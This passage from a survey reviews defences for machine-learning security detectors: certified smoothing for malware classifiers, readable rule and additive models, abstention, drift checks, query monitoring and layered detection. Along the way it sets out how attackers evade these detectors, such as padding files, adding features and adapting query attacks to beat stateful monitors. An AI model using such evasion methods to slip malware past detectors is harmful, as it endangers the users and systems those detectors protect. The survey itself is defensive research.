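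μ − (1 − p^r) ≥ ½, or r ≤ log(1.5 − μ) / log p

With p = 0.995 and 90% of the votes, the guarantee covers 101 bytes. Even a unanimous vote gives only 138. Deleting more bytes extends the guarantee, but leaves the detector less of the file to judge. These are results from one of the two collections of Windows programs that Huang and colleagues used:

| Bytes deleted | Median guarantee | Accuracy on unaltered files |
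|---|---|---|
| None | none | 98.9% |
| 99% | 68 bytes | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 137 bytes | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 688 bytes | 83.7% |

On the other collection, accuracy fell much further, from 98.9% to 86.9%, when the detector deleted 99% of the bytes. Each guarantee also takes on the order of a thousand classifications per file. The detector estimates μ from a sample of variations, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

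A guarantee of 137 bytes covers an enormous number of altered files, but it amounts to a median of 0.06% of the file's size. Requiring fewer malicious votes to flag a file raised the median guarantee for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without lowering accuracy. An attacker can still add far more than that, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises the method for this reason.

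Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks without limiting the size of the changes they could make, and adapted the gradient-based ones to the smoothed detector. Four of the six made changes well beyond what the guarantee covers. The smoothed detector still resisted four of the six better than the unprotected one did, and it cut the success rate of one attack with no known defence by 20 percentage points. Smoothing can therefore help against larger changes too, but how much it helps can only be measured by testing, and a stronger attack may overturn the results.

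*AdaptDel* (2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the input, which improves the trade-off between accuracy and the size of the guarantee. Other methods split a file into chunks, classify each chunk and take a vote. If 14 of 20 chunks are classified as malicious, a change confined to two chunks leaves at least 12 malicious votes, however many bytes it alters, but a change spread over five chunks could leave only nine. Huang and colleagues object that many published attacks change the file in more than one place.

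Smoothing can also work on features instead of bytes. Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, randomly set groups of *EMBER* features to zero and add noise to some of the others. They calculate the guaranteed distance as

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the winning share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a distance on the bell curve. In their example, 90 of 100 votes and σ = 0.3 give an R of about 0.23. Unless the features are on a reduced scale, adding a single byte to a file changes its recorded size by 1, which is already more than four times that distance.

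The formula comes from smoothing that adds noise to every input number, but Giri and colleagues add noise to only some of them, so their guarantee would need its own proof. Their tests are also weak evidence of resistance to evasion. They altered malicious programs with a tool that rewrites code without trying to fool any particular detector, and the unprotected classifier still caught 99.80% of them, compared with 99.86% for the smoothed one. A large difference appeared only when they also disturbed 40% of the feature groups at random. The unprotected classifier's detection rate then fell to 84.1%, while the smoothed one's was 99.6%. But the smoothed classifier had trained on random disturbance, and an attacker would choose the changes rather than make them at random.

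## Can a detector be made readable, or evasion made visible?

Most of these defences don't make a detector easier to read, and smoothing makes it harder, because the verdict becomes a vote over many damaged copies of a file. Some researchers build detectors simple enough for a person to read, so that a reviewer might find a weak spot before an attacker does. Others accept an unreadable detector and watch for signs that someone is evading it.

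### Small trees, rule lists and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then conditions in which the first match decides the verdict. A small decision tree is similar. An analyst can print one with 20 leaves on a single page and check every path.

Additive models can handle more features. *InterpretML* (2019) introduces one called the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which computes

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

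Here E[y] is the probability that the input is harmful, g converts it to a scale on which contributions add up, and β₀ is a constant. Each function f depends on a single feature. In the toy mail filter these functions would be straight lines, but in an EBM they can take any shape. Training adjusts one feature's function slightly, moves on to the next, and cycles through all the features many times. To explain a verdict, an analyst looks up one value per feature and adds them.

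The analyst can also plot each function and check whether its shape makes sense. Suppose the curve for the number of links in a mail rises up to four links, stays level, and drops steeply at twelve. The analyst may find that nearly all the training mails with twelve or more links were newsletters from one shop. A scammer could exploit the drop by adding links. Keeping the curve level beyond four links prevents this, but the filter may then flag the newsletters.

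*Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) uses an EBM to find certain storm clouds in satellite images, and describes such edits as changing which regions of feature space lead to a detection. A linear model doesn't allow them, because it has only one weight for links, and changing that weight affects every mail that contains a link.

A purely additive model cannot reproduce the toy network with three units. In that network, extra links could raise or lower the score depending on the prices, but an additive model must change the score by the same amount, f(5) − f(3), whenever an email goes from three links to five. To capture such interactions, EBMs can include some functions of two features, which an analyst can view as a coloured map. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) notes that these pair terms make the model less transparent, and that a weighted combination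 of many rules can also reduce transparency. An EBM that used all 2,568 numbers in *EMBER2024* would have 2,568 curves to check even without pair terms.

### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for using readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would amount to the model itself, so a simpler one has to be wrong somewhere. An explanation may also predict the model's verdicts correctly but use different features. For example, TRUSTEE's surrogate tree for the VPN detector matched every verdict on the test data but missed most of the shortcuts the network could use.

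Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, particularly when the data have meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Interpretable results mattered much more than the choice of algorithm, because they helped the team find problems in the data and false assumptions about how they had arisen.

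Results on security data partly support this. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (2026) compares small trees with larger models at detecting attempts to flood a network with traffic. *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024) uses a neural network that yields logical rules to detect malware in the *EMBER* data.

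| Data | Readable model | Result | Opaque model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floods, CIC-DDoS2019 | Tree with 20 leaves | F1 99.39% | 300 boosted trees | F1 99.20% |
| Floods, CICIoT23 | Tree of depth five | F1 99.76% | Boosted trees | F1 99.99% |
| Floods, Edge-IIoTset | Tree of depth five | F1 87.60% | Boosted trees | F1 99.94% |
| Malware, *EMBER* | Logic network, 10 features | Accuracy 80.1% | Boosted trees | Accuracy 93.6% |
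| Malware, *EMBER* | Logic network, 100 features | Accuracy 92.1% | Neural network | Accuracy 95% |

The tie on CIC-DDoS2019 is weak evidence about harder tasks, because a single rule that looked for large, uniform packets in quick succession covered 21,444 of the 21,547 attack examples in the test data. The large gap on Edge-IIoTset may reflect a difference in inputs rather than the small tree's readability. The small tree received one traffic record at a time, while the boosted trees received summaries of 16, and a single decision tree given the same summaries scored 99.40%. The study uses Edge-IIoTset only as a consistency check, because 99.8% of its test records also occurred in the training data.

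Reading the tree was useful on CICIoT23, much as it had been in New York. The main attack rules required the time between packets to fall in a range far too high for a flood. The feature behaved like a record of when the traffic was captured, and the study flags it as a probable fault in the dataset. The accuracy figures did not reveal the problem because those rules correctly classified all 451,226 test examples they covered.

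For malware, the logic network came within three points of the best opaque model in the table. But with 100 features, it wrongly flagged 9.0% of harmless files, compared with 6.1% for the boosted trees and 4.8% for the neural network. The accuracy figure also describes the network, not the rules people read. The most accurate version of the extracted rules was too complex to follow, so the paper simplified them.

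An EBM for Windows malware had a similar problem with false alarms. De Mello, Lemos and Simoni report in *Explainable Boosting Classifier for Malware Detection and Local Explanation* that it caught 98% of the malware, but one in five of its alerts was false. Their poster describes unfinished work, with the features still under development.

*DeepWeave* (2026) keeps a neural network but ties its alerts about network attacks to named rules. One version can raise an alert only when at least one rule is satisfied. Another could have raised alerts through the neural network alone but never did in the tests. Recall, the share of attacks caught, ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 across the attack classes. As the training data grew, however, the system relied more on rules that combine the neural network's output with broader conditions. An analyst can read such a rule without knowing why the neural network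 gave the output that it did.

### Readable detectors still have gaps

Rudin's argument depends on meaningful features, and making a model readable does not make its features meaningful. An analyst can plot an EBM's curve for one entry in a byte histogram but has no idea what shape it should have. The logic network avoided this problem by using yes-or-no properties with recognisable names. One of its rules flags files that have no digital signature and contain a section with highly random content, which suggests packing. A security expert judged all the rules shown in the paper to be meaningful, but Mohammed and Zhang treat packing and missing signatures as shortcuts. A readable rule lets people debate whether it relies on shortcuts, which a list of 2,568 weights would not, but it does not settle the question.

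A readable model can also change a lot between training runs. Across ten runs on CICIoT23, the overlap between the trees' five most important features averaged only 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight of the trees began with one feature and two with another. Each tree shows exactly how it classifies its inputs, but a reviewer who approves one has to review the new tree when the team retrains the model.

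A model that is easy to read can still be evaded. Anyone can see all the weights of the toy mail filter, yet a scam containing the words "meeting" and "regards" still gets past it. A real example is Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware that reports the features with the largest weights for each app. These explanations are exact because a linear model's score is the sum of its weights. Yet Melis and colleagues recount earlier work in which adding a negligible number of features was enough to evade Drebin, which used more than a million.

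Small models may be especially easy to evade if they depend on very few features. In the flood study, the most important feature accounted for 50.5% to 95.4% of the trees' total importance, depending on the dataset. An attacker who could control that feature might need to change little else. The accuracy figures in the table don't measure this risk, because nobody had altered the traffic to evade the trees.

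### Do robustness and readability come together?

There is some evidence that adversarial training makes an image classifier's gradients easier to interpret. Following an ordinary network's gradient to raise a picture's score for "dog" usually produces a grainy version of the original. With an adversarially trained network, the same procedure makes the picture look more like a dog. Researchers call gradients of this second kind perceptually aligned.

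Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in networks protected by randomised smoothing. Smoothing works quite differently from adversarial training, so the result supports the idea that the effect comes from robustness itself rather than from one training method.

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link in the other direction by training networks to have recognisable gradients. They found that these networks were significantly more robust, and that robustness increased as the gradients aligned better with human perception. But *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports that adversarial training against only very small changes also produces recognisable gradients, without making the network highly robust.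 A recognisable gradient is therefore weak evidence that a network can withstand an attack.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation. Realistic images form a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. If a network hardly reacts to changes that leave this surface, its gradient must point mostly along it, towards other realistic images. This explanation fits the finding that even limited adversarial training is enough to produce such gradients, since a network can ignore unrealistic changes and still be vulnerable to realistic ones.

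Recognising a dog in a gradient also shows only that the network responds to roughly the right shapes. Reading the decision boundary would mean knowing what condition a picture has to meet to be classified as a dog.

There is little evidence outside images. People can't recognise anything in a list of malware features the way they can in a picture. The nearest equivalent is work by Melis and colleagues, who found that evenly spread attributions were strongly associated with robustness in one kind of Android detector but only weakly in another. Spreading attribution over more features also makes an explanation longer, so robustness and readability may conflict here.

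Monotone classifiers are better evidence that interpretability and resistance to evasion are linked. Rudin lists monotonicity among the constraints that can make a model interpretable, because a reader knows which way each feature moves the score. The same property stops an attacker from lowering the score by adding features. But a monotone detector can still be unreadable, as with the Android detector MalSets, which turns each feature into 200 numbers that an analyst can't interpret.

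### Setting doubtful inputs aside

A detector can refer uncertain cases to a person. Suppose the toy mail filter passed mails that score up to 1.5, flagged those above 2.5 and sent the rest to a person. The padded scam, which scores 1.7, would go to the person. So would six other kinds of mail out of the 32, including the school's message about its prize-giving.

In *When Not to Classify*, Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017) argue that detecting an attack is often more useful than correctly classifying the altered input. If the attacker made the input and is the only one who sees the result, a correct classification helps nobody else. They check for unusual patterns in a network's inner layers before accepting its classification, and report good detection of three kinds of attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images.

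*EGAMA-RC* (Nti, 2026) decides which malware verdicts to accept automatically, based on the main model's confidence and how far several models agree. On 152,000 test samples from three datasets, it accepted 93.12% of the verdicts, and 99.86% of those were correct. Analysts would have to review the other 10,465 samples, which would take about 870 hours at five minutes each. The share needing review ranged from 2% in one dataset to 40% in another. With an earlier fixed threshold for novelty, the system had flagged all 8,790 test samples in one dataset as possibly new.

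Setting aside low-confidence verdicts catches evasions that end up close to the boundary but misses those that end up far on the harmless side. In the Cylance case, added text moved a hacking tool almost to the harmless end of the scale, so a confidence check would have let it through. Nti's novelty test may not help with such files either. It compares measures such as confidence and agreement rather than the file's own features, so a file that all the models confidently misjudge would look much like a harmless one.

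Attacks sharply reduced the accuracy of Nti's classifiers, to 38% for one neural network. The paper doesn't report how many of these altered samples the system would have sent to review, and it leaves attacks on the whole system to future work. Such attacks might succeed, since Jafari and Shameli-Sendi usually evaded Android detectors even when those had a second model to spot tampering.

### Unstable explanations as a warning

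Nti also considers whether an unstable explanation could be a sign of trouble. The system lists the features with the most SHAP credit, disturbs the input slightly and makes the list again. If T and T′ are the two lists, their overlap is

J = |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|

Two lists of five features that share four have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67. A low overlap might mean that the input lies where the model's behaviour changes quickly, as it often does near a boundary.

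The results so far give little reason to rely on changes in explanations to detect evasion. In one test, an attack changed 12.5% of a neural network's predictions, yet the overlap between the top-five lists was 0.95. An alarm based on that overlap would not have gone off in most cases. Nti records explanation stability only for later inspection, not to decide which files go to review.

False alarms are also likely, because LIME and SHAP can rank features differently each time they explain the same input, and a warning system would have to separate this random variation from the effect of an attack. TreeSHAP avoids this randomness, but the explanation of an ordinary file near a decision boundary could still be unstable. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) also cites earlier work showing that attackers can manipulate explanations.

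### Watching for change in the data

Detectors lose accuracy as malware and harmless software change. Alharbi and Syed describe an Android detector whose F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Their own design, which they have not yet tested, checks for this drift each week by using statistical tests to compare new files and their scores with those from an earlier period. It also flags any file whose score is unusual for the class the detector assigned to it.

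The weekly tests could reveal a large campaign in which many altered files share the same additions, but they would probably miss a targeted attack. *EMBER2024* contains 45,000 Windows files for each week, so 50 altered copies would be about 0.1% of that week's files. The check on single files uses only the detector's score, so it has the same weakness as other checks on confidence.

A change in the data also does not always mean an attack. It may come from a new version of a popular program or from faulty records. In the flood study, a neural network's false positive rate rose to 45.3% on traffic from another day, probably because one file had its records in random order, which mixed harmless traffic with attacks. If so, retraining the model to correct for drift would not have fixed the faulty file.

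Making a detector harder to evade can make evasion harder to notice. According to *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018), a strict detector accepts only inputs that closely resemble harmless ones. An attacker who gets past it has therefore learned to produce close imitations, which neither a drift test nor a retrained model can easily separate from harmless inputs. Sethi and colleagues find similar problems with complex and randomised detectors.

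One proposal is to use a simpler detector that keeps some of the defender's knowledge hidden from the attacker. Suppose a mail filter uses only "prize" and "urgent", while the defender also knows that nearly all honest mail contains "regards". A scammer could easily evade this filter by rewording the offer, but would have no reason to add "regards", so a sudden rise in mail without it would stand out. The drawback is that more attacks succeed before anyone notices, which may be tolerable for spam but not for ransomware.

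### Watching for probing queries

An attacker who learns from a detector's answers has to send many inputs, and these often resemble each other. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed a stateful detector, which stores recent queries and looks for suspiciously similar ones. This can reveal an attack before it succeeds, which checks on single files cannot do.

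Chen and colleagues themselves described a way to disguise the similarity. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a later monitor, found that the original one detected only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, so a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) adapted existing attacks to four monitors, including *Blacklight* and the original. The attacks' success rate had been close to zero against the best of these monitors, but after adaptation it was almost 100% against all four.

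Results for malware look better but are less settled. *MalProtect* (2023) looks for several signs of an attack instead of similarity alone. Query attacks evaded unmonitored detectors more than 70% of the time on average, and usually evaded detectors with earlier monitors at least 60% of the time. With *MalProtect*, the rate peaked at about 18%. *MalProtect* was not among the four monitors that the adapted attacks defeated, so those results are not evidence for or against the 18% figure.

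Honest users send similar files too. A software developer may submit twenty versions of one program in a week while trying to clear up a false positive. Attackers can evade a monitor that flags only near-identical queries by making their queries less alike, but a monitor that also flags looser matches will flag the developer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate that reflect this trade-off, and finds the same pattern in experiments on several datasets.

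Query monitoring also cannot observe an attacker's practice on a purchased copy of the product or on a substitute model. Such an attacker may send the real detector only the finished file.

### Several detectors and a human reviewer

An ensemble combines several models, and disagreement among them can signal evasion. If an attacker alters a file to fool one model, the others may still detect it. Sethi and colleagues review earlier studies in which combining models trained on different features or samples made evasion harder.

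The benefit depends on how differently the models fail. In Nti's tests, alterations designed on another model cut the accuracy of boosted trees to 48.3%. The alterations were made to lists of features, and nobody checked them in working malware, but the result suggests that models of different types can share a weakness.

Nti's results also show how easily a disagreement alarm can be useless. The system escalates a file if more than half of the models disagree with the most common verdict. With only two possible verdicts, the most common one always has at least half of the votes, so the alarm can never go off, and it didn't on any of the 152,000 samples. The system also has a lower threshold of one quarter, which can still send a file to ordinary review.

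Whatever the models set aside goes to people, who can examine only a small part of it. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025) studied alerts from an educational institution's network. In about five weeks, 489 written rules raised 24.5 million alerts, roughly 680,000 a day, and none of them came from a real incident. The researchers added 616 alerts from ten replayed attacks, which made up about one in 40,000 of the total.

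DeepCASE groups alerts by what happened on the same computer shortly before. Analysts label a sample from each group, and the system automatically applies that label to new alerts that resemble the group. Analysts see a new alert only if the system's confidence is too low, the type of event is unknown or no group is similar. They would therefore never see an attack that resembles a group of harmless alerts closely enough.

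Teuwen and colleagues found that the extreme shortage of real attacks worsened both the classifications and their explanations. Switching off noisy rules helped, but doing so can also remove the only rule that would have detected an attack. Human review is therefore most useful for cases that a system already flags as unusual, and adds little against an evasion that looks ordinary.

### When the layers share a weakness

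Layered detection is often justified by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1%. More generally, for miss rates p and q whose mistakes have a correlation of ρ,

P(both miss) = pq + ρ × √( p(1 − p) × q(1 − q) )

The two detectors together miss 5.5% of attacks with a correlation of 0.5 and 10% with a correlation of 1, at which point the second detector adds nothing.

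An attacker who can choose the input makes this worse, because average miss rates no longer matter. Two layers that use closely related evidence can be little stronger than the better one alone. In Xu and colleagues' tests on two PDF detectors, an attacker who started by evading Hidost would have beaten both detectors for at least 388 of the 500 original files. Files made to evade PDFrate almost never got past Hidost, so a test with only those files would have overstated Hidost's value as a second layer.

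Combining detectors helps more when the same change cannot evade all of them. Text added to a malicious file may lower a classifier's score without altering what the program does, so a tool that watches running programs still has a chance to catch it. AMIDES runs a learned classifier alongside written rules, so an attacker must avoid both matching a rule exactly and resembling a match. Query monitoring complements both approaches if the attacker has to probe the live system. An input could still evade every layer in any of these combinations, but finding one takes more work.

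Each layer also adds false alarms. If three layers each independently flag 1% of harmless inputs, and any one can raise an alert, together they flag almost 3%. Even one layer can produce more false alerts than a team can handle. In the flood study, a system that combined a small tree with a neural network made 340 decisions a second and produced about 7,400 false alerts an hour when its target false positive rate was 1%. Lowering the target to 0.1% reduced this to 313 an hour, while the share of missed attacks rose only from 0.08% to 0.11%.

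Requiring two layers to agree before raising an alert reduces false alarms, but then an attacker needs to evade only one of them. The same is true if one layer can overrule the others, as the neural network in Cylance's product reportedly could.
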